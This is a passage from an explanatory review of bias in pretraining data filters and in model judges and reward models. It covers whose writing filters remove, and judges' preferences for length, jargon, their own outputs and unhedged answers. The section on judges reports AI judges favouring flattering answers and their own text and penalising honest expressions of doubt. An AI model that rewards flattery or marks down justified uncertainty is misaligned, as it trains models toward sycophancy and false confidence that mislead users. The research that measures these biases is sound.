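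Developers also use benchmarks to choose among quality filters. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 because it gave the best balance of benchmark scores, and the DCLM developers chose their reference set and cut-off in the same way. The eight benchmarks that Penedo and colleagues used are all multiple-choice tests scored by accuracy, so they could not detect the loss of justified doubt described in the previous section. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only on academic benchmarks, and that an evaluation closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

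## Whose writing do filters leave out?

A filter that favours certain topics and styles also favours the people who write that way. Gururangan, Card and colleagues measured this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) by testing GPT-3's quality filter on articles from American high-school newspapers.

### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

The researchers rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's published description. They trained a classifier to distinguish a random sample of Common Crawl from a reference set of Wikipedia articles, books and pages linked from Reddit, and it classified about 92% of the test text correctly. They used it to score 910,000 newspaper articles that 1,410 schools published between 2010 and 2019. School newspapers suit this test because the kind of publication stays the same while the writers' circumstances vary. The researchers knew nothing about individual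 students, but they could match each school to census data for its area.

Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and an article about sport scored 25 points higher, other things being equal. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5. Many hedges contain one of those pronouns, so the filter may also give lower scores to openly tentative writing, although the study did not test this.

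The researchers next compared the average scores of 968 schools. Each of these differences went with a score about one point higher, with the others held constant:

- a county whose population was 14 percentage points more urban;
- a neighbourhood where 17 percentage points more adults had a college degree;
- home values twice as high;
- four times as many students.

Each of these effects is small, but they add up. By the study's estimates, a school in a wholly urban county would score about 12 points higher than one in a wholly rural county if it also had four times as many students, local home values were four times as high, and 60% of local adults had degrees instead of 20%. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, so not every result favoured privilege. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

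The likely cause is the reference set. Wikipedia has relatively few rural editors. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, 75% of the documents come from 1% of the websites, and the largest sources are British and American news organisations. A classifier trained on these texts gives higher scores to students who write like professional journalists, and the researchers expected such writing to be more common at wealthier schools.

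The study shows that the scorer is biased. It did not measure how the bias affected GPT-3 or its training data, which also depended on the random element in OpenAI's selection. The sample included only schools that used one website template, so it probably missed both the poorest and the richest schools.

### Factual reliability and literary prizes

A filter that favours educated, urban writers might still be useful if it also favoured accurate or accomplished writing. Gururangan and colleagues checked its scores against three human standards, starting with the factual reliability of news outlets.

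Gururangan and colleagues collected about 9,900 articles from outlets that a media-rating website rated factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it rated unreliable. They compared the filter's scores for the two groups using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible score, this test compares the share of each group that falls below it. It then takes the largest gap and calculates how often chance alone would produce one at least that large. Chance would do so 8.5% of the time (p = 0.085), which is above the usual 5% threshold, so they concluded that there was no difference.

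These samples are large enough to rule out a big difference between reliable and unreliable outlets, though not a small one. If the test used all the articles, a p-value of 0.085 means that the shares of articles the filter would keep from the two groups differ by at most about two percentage points at any cut-off.

However, the ratings apply to outlets, and nobody checked the individual articles, which can be accurate even at an unreliable outlet or wrong at a reliable one. The test shows that the filter cannot sort news sources by reliability, but not that it prefers false statements to true ones. The result also may not hold for other kinds of text. Bad medical advice on an amateur website, for example, might score low because it doesn't read like a newspaper or an encyclopedia.

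The result is unsurprising because the classifier uses only words and short phrases, and unreliable outlets also write in the style of news. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people with an agenda could exploit such weaknesses by writing web text designed to pass the filter. Newer filters whose rubrics include accuracy, such as *Gaperon*'s, may do better, and repeating the comparison of outlets would be an easy way to check.

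The second standard was the grades that examiners gave to 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The grades had a correlation of only 0.12 with the filter's scores, which depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are got filter scores 67 points higher than essays on the baseline question, even after the researchers accounted for grades.

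The filter's scores for books that had won a Pulitzer Prize depended heavily on genre. It rated prize-winning poetry and plays below non-fiction, novels and even fan fiction.

### Different filters remove different people

School newspapers show where writers live but little about what they do. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites that had a page where the owners described themselves. They identified each site's main topic and country, whether it belonged to a person or an organisation, and any roles the owner claimed, such as "teacher" or "mother". They then ran ten filters, six for quality and four for detecting English, on another page chosen at random from each site.

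For most filters, the researchers simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. The share was smaller for two of the language detectors because some pages had tied scores. The Gopher rules instead use fixed limits on features such as length and repetition. The table shows which topic and role lost the largest share of pages under each filter.

| Filter | Removed overall | Topic removed most | Role removed most |
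|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, reference set of Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | 10% | Homes (21%) | Home inspector (33%) |
| Classifier, Reddit-linked pages | 10% | Real estate (20%) | Home inspector (31%) |
| Classifier, pages cited by Wikipedia | 10% | Blogs (21%) | Quilter (25%) |
| Classifier, Wikipedia | 10% | Cleaning services (22%) | Wedding planner (21%) |
| Perplexity, model trained on Wikipedia | 10% | Fashion (24%) | Jewelry designer (17%) |
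| Gopher rules | About 28% | Fashion (47%) | Jewelry designer (42%) |
| English detector, fastText | 10% | Fashion (21%) | Lighting designer (19%) |
| English detector, CLD3 | 10% | Fashion (19%) | Lighting designer (24%) |
| English detector, CLD2 | 5% | Equipment (13%) | Prize laureate (13%) |
| English detector, langdetect | 9% | Online shops (11%) | Production designer (11%) |

The four classifiers differ only in their reference sets, but they favour pages by different people. When the researchers kept only the top 10% of pages, the classifier based on pages linked from Reddit kept 43% of game developers' pages. The one based on Wikipedia favoured pages by laureates, sopranos and conductors, and ranked pages by people who call themselves "mama" or "momma" among the lowest.

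The topics a filter favors depend on its method as well as its reference set. The Wikipedia classifier and the Wikipedia perplexity filter were trained on the same source, but their topic rankings had a correlation of only 0.38. The perplexity filter's ranking was much closer to that of the fastText English detector (0.86). Both ranked fashion sites and online shops low, partly because many pages on those sites are lists of product names. The original pages may have relied on pictures, which text filters don't process.

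Filters disagree, so applying several in a row can remove a different group at each step. For example, the Wikipedia classifier placed 35% of laureates' pages in its top tenth, while CLD2 removed laureates more often than any other role. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, so they did not measure the combined effect.

Filters did not always favour the powerful. Every filter preferred individuals' pages to organisations' pages overall, partly because organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay for professional editing. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on the five model-based quality filters, but the effect was small. The researchers found no significant link between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

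Region mattered most for the English detectors. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Topic explains part of this gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to the equipment category, which scored poorly. But all four detectors still scored Asian pages lowest after the researchers accounted for topic and length. Some of these pages were multilingual, and others contained names of people, places or products that the detectors mistook for another language. The actual share of pages lost may be larger, because the researchers had already excluded pages that fastText considered unlikely to be English.

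Being removed is not always bad for the writer because, as the paper points out, some people would prefer that nobody trained a model on their work.

### Dialect

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, which many but not all African Americans use. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 pretraining datasets for AAL and tested 16 filters on it, including the FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and QuRating filters described in the previous section.

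African American Language (AAL) was rare in every dataset, and rarest in FineWeb-Edu, where it made up 0.0009% of documents. It was roughly 30 times as common in a sample of FineWeb, the parent collection, at about 0.03%. The researchers also ran the 16 filters on equal numbers of web documents labelled as AAL and as White Mainstream English, the variety common in American schools and news. Thirteen filters scored the AAL documents lower on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia in their reference sets, which is surprising given how formal Wikipedia is.

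These results are weaker than they look, because the researchers found AAL with a classifier trained on tweets, and it made many mistakes on web pages. Three annotators who speak AAL checked a sample from C4, an older web dataset. They found recognisable features of AAL in only 23% of the documents that the classifier had rated at least 90% likely to be AAL. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the apparent bias against AAL may therefore come from filters correctly removing junk. The AAL documents in the test of the 16 filters were also about a third shorter on average, and some filters favour longer documents.

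Letting more of this text through might not represent AAL speakers better. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some of those came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. When Deas and colleagues tested other sources of AAL, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation above both tweets and hip-hop lyrics. But such transcripts are scarce online, so it may matter more which sources are used than which filter.

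### Exporting an English standard

Most quality classifiers were made for English, and developers now adapt them to other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) had a language model translate about five million documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. The resulting filter applies an American developer's idea of educational value to pages in other languages, such as Basque.

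The researchers kept the top 10% of pages within each language, so a page in Portuguese competed only with other Portuguese pages. They then trained models on the selected text and tested them, which most audits of bias do not do. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the average benchmark score rose from 38.5% with unfiltered data to 41.4% with the adapted FineWeb-Edu filter. Its score on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, rose from 28.2% to 29.1%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the INCLUDE score barely changed and did not fall.

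The evidence on cultural knowledge is less complete. On CulturalBench, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.6% with the adapted filter and 61.4% with a filter developed from multilingual data. When the researchers trained the adapted filter on English text alone, the score fell to 59.3%. Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that adapting a classifier to other languages does not in itself add cultural bias if the original classifier has none. They report no CulturalBench result for a model given the same further training on unfiltered data, so the results don't show whether both kinds of filter remove cultural knowledge that ordinary web text would have supplied.

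### Filters for harm

Developers also filter out text they consider harmful, such as pornography and hate speech. Like quality classifiers, these harm filters can favour traits that their criteria do not name. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four harm filters for pretraining data and three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers after deployment. They ran all seven on sentences from Common Crawl and compared how often each flagged sentences that mentioned particular groups.

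| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Central American mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter: Shutterstock list of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Filter: Hatebase list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Filter: Dolma toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| Filter: HateBERT abuse classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Guardrail: Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
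| Guardrail: MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Guardrail: Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

The paper concludes that both filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, but only one of the four pretraining filters, the Shutterstock word list, did so. That list also accounts for the Central American result. A word list cannot distinguish pornography from sex education or a film review. The 99.3% rate for Central American mentions may also mean that they came from a narrow range of pages, such as sexual advertisements.

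According to the paper, the percentages come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions should add up to at least 100%, but they add up to only 77%. Either way, the percentages do not apply to ordinary web text, so the size of the difference there is uncertain.

The researchers asked two linguistics students to review 500 sentences to see whether people would make the same decisions. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. They agreed with each other on 85% of sentences. These figures are also hard to generalise, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. A random sample of flagged text would probably contain more obvious pornography and abuse, and reviewers might keep less of it.

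This audit measures who is written about, whereas the studies of school newspapers and personal websites measure who is writing. A filter could delete every sentence that mentions transgender people and still keep a transgender author's posts about gardening, so the model would learn from that author's writing but learn less about transgender people. A filter could also remove a community's own writing but keep newspaper articles about it. The same filter can remove both writing about a group and writing by its members. The makers of C4 also used the Shutterstock list, and Deas and colleagues found that it reduced the share of documents labelled as AAL from 0.11% to 0.07%.

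### Is every standard of quality a language ideology?

Sociolinguists use the term "language ideology" for the often unspoken beliefs that people use to justify treating some ways of speaking or writing as better than others. Gururangan and colleagues argue that every quality filter contains one, and that a developer who uses Wikipedia and news as the reference set has decided, intentionally or not, whose language is worth learning from. They conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose. In *Language Models*, Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) similarly call the choice of better training data "a subjective question of values and norms".

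The opposing view is that developers have to choose some standard and can justify it by its results. Common Crawl contains huge amounts of spam, duplicated notices and broken code, and training on all of it would waste computing power. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) cites the FineWeb-Edu result that a model trained on 38 billion filtered tokens can match one trained on 350 billion unfiltered tokens. Such a large reduction in training data benefits almost everyone who builds or uses a model, including people whose writing the filter tends to remove.

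The two sides agree on some points and disagree mainly over whether good benchmark results are enough to justify a filter. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable and that their own comparison standards are not neutral, noting, for instance, that white authors had won 84% of Pulitzer Prizes by 2016. They also say that developers could reasonably choose a source for performance, as long as they state that reason openly.

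Benchmark scores are not enough to judge a filter if the benchmarks leave out the same people as the filter. Deas and colleagues argue that common benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language (AAL), so a developer can remove nearly all of it from the training data without lowering the scores. Results can also count against a filter. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Gao in which aggressive use of a GPT-3-style filter made models worse at downstream tasks.

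Justifying a filter by its use is therefore reasonable, but only for uses that someone has tested. A medical assistant, for example, should understand patients who write in AAL, but that does not mean it should reply in AAL. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. A single quality score cannot distinguish language a model should understand from language it should produce.

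Serrano and colleagues expect developers to customise training data for different communities and applications. Developers could also label separate properties of each document and decide how much text with each property to include. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) does this for cultural scope, which it models explicitly because standard quality filters carry implicit cultural biases.

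## Do model judges prefer long, polished text and text like their own?

Like the quality classifiers used on web pages, the model judges and reward models that score answers in post-training can favour traits their developers did not intend to reward.

### How scores become training data

A developer samples several answers to the same prompt, as Meta did for Llama 3, and a judge or reward model scores each one. The developer can then train the model on the highest-scoring answer and discard the rest. The developer can also pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and train the model to make the first more probable and the second less probable. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward.

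A reward model learns to score from pairs of answers that people or other models have already compared. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a reward model in effect adds 0.4 points for a numbered list. If two answers are otherwise equal, the formula gives a 60% chance that the rater will choose the one with the list. But a filter that always keeps the higher-scoring answer will keep the one with the list every time the two are otherwise equal, and even when the other answer is better by less than 0.4 points.

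The two answers in a preference pair usually differ in several ways at once. If the preferred answer is more accurate and also 200 words longer, training on the pair reinforces both accuracy and length.

### Changing one feature at a time

To separate such features, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They studied length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature. Because rewriting can also change an answer in unplanned ways, GPT-4o then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

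The researchers tested four reward models trained on the same open preference dataset, and three model judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip. The paper calls this disagreement with people "miscalibration", though it has nothing to do with how confident a model is.

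A strong model preference sometimes matches human taste. The models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the padded version, but people liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. The three model judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose flattering answers roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time.

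These figures show how often the exaggerated version wins, but not by how much. In a real filter, candidate answers also differ in accuracy and completeness, so a slight preference for jargon might decide few cases.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The corresponding figure for jargon was 54.4%. A reward model can learn from such imbalances to treat lists and jargon as signs of quality, and it can also exaggerate the pattern. In the experiment, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's.

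This explanation fits jargon better than vagueness. The correlation between annotators' choices and vagueness was about the same in the training data as in the experiment, yet the reward models still preferred vague answers that people did not. Something else may contribute. For example, vague answers tend to contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers then tried to repair the reward models with counterfactual training examples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon or padding, and had GPT-4o add it only to the rejected answer. After further training on these examples and some ordinary comparisons, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

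| Feature | What the rewriting adds | Change in disagreement with people after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Redundant wording | −3.4 points |
| Structure | Lists | +4.7 points |
| Jargon | Unnecessary technical terms | −17.1 points |
| Flattery | Praise for the user and agreement with their views | +3.8 points |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims instead of a few specific ones | −22.8 points |

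The repair worked best where the reward models and people had disagreed most. It slightly increased disagreement over lists and flattery, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured either more often than people did. The new examples present a feature only as a sign of a worse answer, so the method is better suited to features that people dislike than to those they find useful in moderation.

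Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models but did not use them to select training data for another model. Their study therefore shows that this kind of bias can be reduced in a reward model, but not how reducing it would affect the answers of a model trained on the data that reward model selects.

### Length in ordinary answers

Rewriting answers to isolate a feature also exaggerates it. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) instead compared model judges with people on 2,205 pairs of ordinary answers in seven languages, including English, Hindi and Yoruba. They tested twelve judges released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not train any model on the judges' choices.

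On average, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people chose it in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more often than people did. This 4.7-point gap matters when verdicts become training pairs. If a developer made 1,000 pairs at these rates, the longer answer would win 298 more pairs than it lost under the judges' verdicts, compared with 204 under people's, making the training signal in favour of length about 46% larger.

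The gap also depends on how much the answers differ in length. For overall quality, it disappeared when the lengths differed by less than 25% and grew to 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long. A filter choosing among answers of similar length would therefore show little of this bias in a single round, though small shifts could add up over many rounds.

The gap also depended on the criterion. It was 6.5 points when judges assessed which answer sounded more natural and 1.4 points when they assessed which better fulfilled the request, so a narrower question may leave less room for a preference for length. The gap varied by language too. It was 7.5 to 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, and roughly zero in Hindi and Yoruba once the researchers excluded three judges that often gave no usable verdict.

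However, longer answers often contain more information, and the benchmark can't separate length from information. Some of the judges' extra preference may be for detail that the annotators undervalued. Also, one annotator made each human verdict and a second person reviewed it, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often people would disagree with each other.

Using several judges did not solve the problem. A majority vote of the five best judges did slightly worse than the best single judge. Voting can cancel out preferences peculiar to one judge, but not those they all share. The five agreed with one another more than with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46 against 0.28 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. In more than half of those, the annotator saw a tie but the judges picked a winner.

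When a judge picks a winner between two equally good answers, the resulting preferred-and-rejected pair contains no information about quality. Training on that pair can still reinforce whatever led the judge to choose one answer over the other.

The judges also tended to favour whichever answer they saw first. This bias is less likely to create an implicit value, because the order is not part of the text. If developers randomise the order, the bias adds errors but doesn't consistently favour one kind of answer.

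### Why judges prefer their own text

Mikhailov and colleagues also tested for self-preference by pairing judges with answers from the same model or model family. In nine of the twelve combinations, the judge favoured the related answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest effect was GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers. The exceptions included GPT-4o-mini, which disfavoured GPT-4's answers by 7 points despite favouring its own by 10, and Llama 3.3 70B, which slightly disfavoured its own.

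Researchers disagree about why a model judge prefers its own answers. The answers may actually be better, they may be more predictable to the judge, or the judge may recognise them as its own.

A strong model should often prefer its own answers because they are often the best ones. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that a simple comparison of scores can mistake this for bias, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about win rates. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses the problem with "gold judgments", reference scores that stand in for an answer's actual quality. If a judge's scores average 8 for its own answers and 6 for a rival's, but the gold scores average 7.5 and 6, only half a point of the two-point gap is bias.

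Quality does not fully explain why model judges favour related answers. Mikhailov and colleagues measured how much more a judge favoured these answers than human annotators and a control group of other judges did. If the answers had simply been better, the annotators and the other judges should have favoured them too.

According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and could increase it.

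Real quality and biased grading can also both contribute to a model's preference for its own output. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for a translation test and grade the translations. Each model ranked itself first on average. They can't all be the best translator overall, but each might really be best at translating texts it wrote itself.

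When Xu and colleagues used an independent metric to grade the translations, each model still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on other models' texts. When the models also did the grading, this advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, so part of it came from the choice of texts and part from the grading. In self-training, one model can likewise write the prompts and score the answers, but the researchers did not train a model this way.

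A model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability. If judges favour predictable text in general, they will favour their own answers even if they don't recognise them as their own.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested how far predictability explains a different bias, a preference for answers in English. They gave seven judges a right and a wrong answer to the same question, one in English and one in another language, and told them to ignore the language. Most judges still leaned towards the English answer when the question was in English. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model built for multilingual judging, the correlation between an answer's relative perplexity and the judge's preference was about −0.3 to −0.4. This model therefore tended to prefer more predictable answers, but a correlation of that size accounts for only 9 to 16% of the variation in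 its preferences.

The language of the answer also affected the judges' preferences beyond what perplexity explained, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues caution that their perplexity measurements are noisy, which could make predictability look less important than it is. They tested only the judges and did not train models on the selected answers.

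*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests the explanation more directly by comparing texts of similar predictability. It measures self-preference as a ratio, where values above 1 mean that a judge favours its own outputs. Among the most predictable quarter of texts, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a health benchmark. Predictability alone can't account for the coding result, because both ratios should then be close to 1.

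**Recognition.** In the same paper, judges were also asked whether they had written each output. Self-preference was strongest for outputs they identified as their own, with a ratio of 1.88 on the coding benchmark. This supports the idea that recognition causes self-preference, but does not prove it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, point out that a model may write in a certain style and reward it because it considers that style good. A judge might also be more likely to claim an output as its own when the output is good.

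Lehr and colleagues tested whether a model's preference for itself depends on which model it is told it is. They asked models to match names such as GPT and Gemini with positive or negative words. When GPT-4o was not told its identity, it showed almost no preference for its own name. It made the pairings that favoured GPT more than 90% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, and less than 1% of the time when told it was a rival. The main experiments concern associations with names, which may not carry over to judging unlabelled answers, and the researchers did not train models on the results.

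Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a similar effect in scoring. Ten models rated sets of story requirements that they or other models had picked from a shared list, so the sets carried no trace of any model's writing style. Without labels showing which model had picked each set, self-preference disappeared. With labels, the judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's, whether or not the labels were true.

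Developers can prevent this labelling effect by hiding the source of each answer, but the answer's style remains. Chae and colleagues removed style from their test, so their result doesn't show that blind judging of ordinary answers is fair. The effect of style may depend on the task. In Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026), judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

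The cause of the bias determines when it can affect data selection. Recognition can favour a model's answers in a pool that also contains answers from people or other models. In self-rewarding, every candidate usually comes from the same model, so recognition does little to distinguish them. A preference for predictable text can still affect the choice, because some of a model's answers are more typical of it than others.

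### Scoring answers by likelihood

Some filters use predictability as the score directly. They calculate how probable a model finds each token of an answer, given the prompt and everything before that token, and average the logarithms of those probabilities:

whole-answer score = average of log P(token | prompt and all earlier tokens)

A higher score means lower perplexity. The idea is that a model will learn more easily from text that already seems natural to it.

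*The Signal Is in the Steps* (Just, Ko and Jia, 2025) tested this method for choosing worked solutions to mathematics problems. Stronger "teacher" models wrote the solutions, and a "student" model scored them and then trained on the selected ones. Every candidate had the correct final answer, so the filter only determined which correct solutions the student learned from.

The method worked when all the solutions came from one teacher. For instance, a student trained on the third of QwQ-32B's solutions that it found most probable averaged 38.2% on mathematics tests, compared with 32.0% when trained on the least probable third. In contrast, *Confidence as a Reward* found that low-confidence solutions made better training data, but it took the confidence scores from separate models, not the student.

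Whole-answer scoring failed when the researchers compared several teachers. Students gave the highest scores to solutions by Qwen3-32B but learned least from them. Qwen3-32B's solutions were long and repetitive, and repetition raises the score.

In one solution, the answer 177 appears three times. The student gave the last digit a probability of 16% the first time, 90.4% when the solution checked the result, and 99.99% in the final answer. By the second time, the student could copy the number from earlier in the text, so the higher probabilities do not mean that the calculation had become more reliable. Stating the answer twice more improves the score without adding any new reasoning, because the digit's average log probability rises from −1.83 for the first occurrence alone to −0.64 across all three, which corresponds to a typical probability of 53%.

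A mistake also becomes easy to predict once the text has stated it. In a test sentence stating that 1 + 1 is 3 and that the answer is therefore 3, the first "3" had a probability of 4.9% and the second had 97.7%. Filler also inflates the score, because phrases such as "Okay, so" are easy to predict and long solutions contain many of them.

Just and colleagues reduced the effect by scoring each step locally. They divide a solution into reasoning steps and calculate the average log probability of each step's tokens, given only the prompt and a few preceding steps. The solution's score is the average across steps:

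local score = average over steps of [average log P(token | prompt, recent steps and earlier tokens in this step)]

An answer copied from much earlier in the solution no longer looks almost certain, because the earlier statement is outside the window. Every step also counts equally, so a wordy step has no more influence than a short one. When the window covered 5 to 25% of the preceding steps, the scores ranked the teachers in the same order as the students' later results. At 50 to 75%, the ranking was again the same as with whole-answer scoring.

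The researchers then pooled correct solutions from three teacher models, chose one for each of 817 problems, and trained student models on the chosen solutions. The table shows the students' average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training data | Student with 7 billion parameters | Student with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.3% | 44.5% |
| Random choice | 40.7% | 65.1% |
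| Highest whole-answer score | 41.2% | 63.2% |
| Highest local score | 44.0% | 72.6% |

For the larger student, whole-answer scoring did worse than choosing at random and 9.4 points worse than local scoring. Much of local scoring's advantage may come from favouring the best teacher, since training the larger student on QwQ-32B's solutions alone gave 71.9%. But a developer who wanted to use only the best teacher would first need to identify it, and local scores from only 200 problems were enough to rank the three teachers correctly.

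Unlike most research on judges, this experiment measured how the filter's preference affected the trained model. It mainly measured accuracy, so it does not show whether students trained on repetitive solutions become more repetitive. Whole-answer selection also produced a lower training loss than local selection, so a developer who looked only at training loss would have chosen the worse filter.

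One weakness of local scoring is that steps can still score well when they follow correctly from an earlier error. The researchers could not measure how often this happens because they had already removed every solution with a wrong final answer. A developer without an answer key would need another way to catch such errors.

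## Do model judges mark down doubt and reward agreement?

A judge's preference against expressed doubt, or for agreement with the user, would bear directly on honesty, whereas length and polish are matters of style.

### The same answers with and without doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that changes how sure an answer sounds without changing its content. The researchers took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Newbing, another chatbot, had given to factual questions. GPT-4o added a phrase of certainty ("I am confident that") or doubt ("I'm not sure, but"), chosen from those that language models use most. Human annotators then corrected versions that sounded unnatural. Five model judges saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the answer, and decided whether that version was right. The table shows how often they accepted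 GPT-4's answers.

| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right, with certainty | Right, with doubt | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

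The judges were given the reference answer, so they did not need to use expressions of doubt to judge whether an answer was correct. Yet GPT-4o accepted 19 percentage points fewer of the correct answers when they expressed doubt. Its penalty for doubt was smaller on Newbing's answers, at 6.6 points. The researchers conclude that more capable judges are less affected, but GPT-4o had the second-largest penalty of the five judges, and GPT-4-turbo slightly favoured doubt.

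If 30% of the right answers in a pool contained a hedge, keeping only those GPT-4o accepted would lower that share to about 25% at these rates, and keeping only those Llama-3-8B accepted would lower it to about 18%.

Phrases of certainty did not help either. None of the five judges accepted more of GPT-4's correct answers when they included such phrases, and four accepted fewer. These judges favour plain statements, so a model trained on their selections would be more likely to learn to leave out "I'm not sure" than to add "certainly".

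In a second part of EMBER, judges choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same instruction. GPT-4o chose the right one 93.3% of the time when neither expressed doubt, 88.3% when only the right one did, and 96.2% when only the wrong one did. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%. When both answers expressed doubt, accuracy was about the same as when neither did. The bias therefore matters most in a pool that mixes hedged and unhedged answers.

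The bias against doubt also matters more when neither answer is clearly wrong. When Llama-3-70B compared ordinary answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added expressions of doubt to GPT-4o's answers alone, that fell to 22.8%. Llama-3-70B had penalized doubt by only three points when grading GPT-4's correct answers one at a time. A developer who builds preference pairs could get a strong signal against hedging from a judge that looks nearly unbiased when grading single answers.

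People marked the factual answers almost identically in all three versions, with an accuracy of 87.3% for plain and certain answers and 87.0% for doubtful ones. The comparison used 100 answers, and people also had the reference answer. It doesn't show how people would choose between two open-ended answers they couldn't check.

### Newer judges

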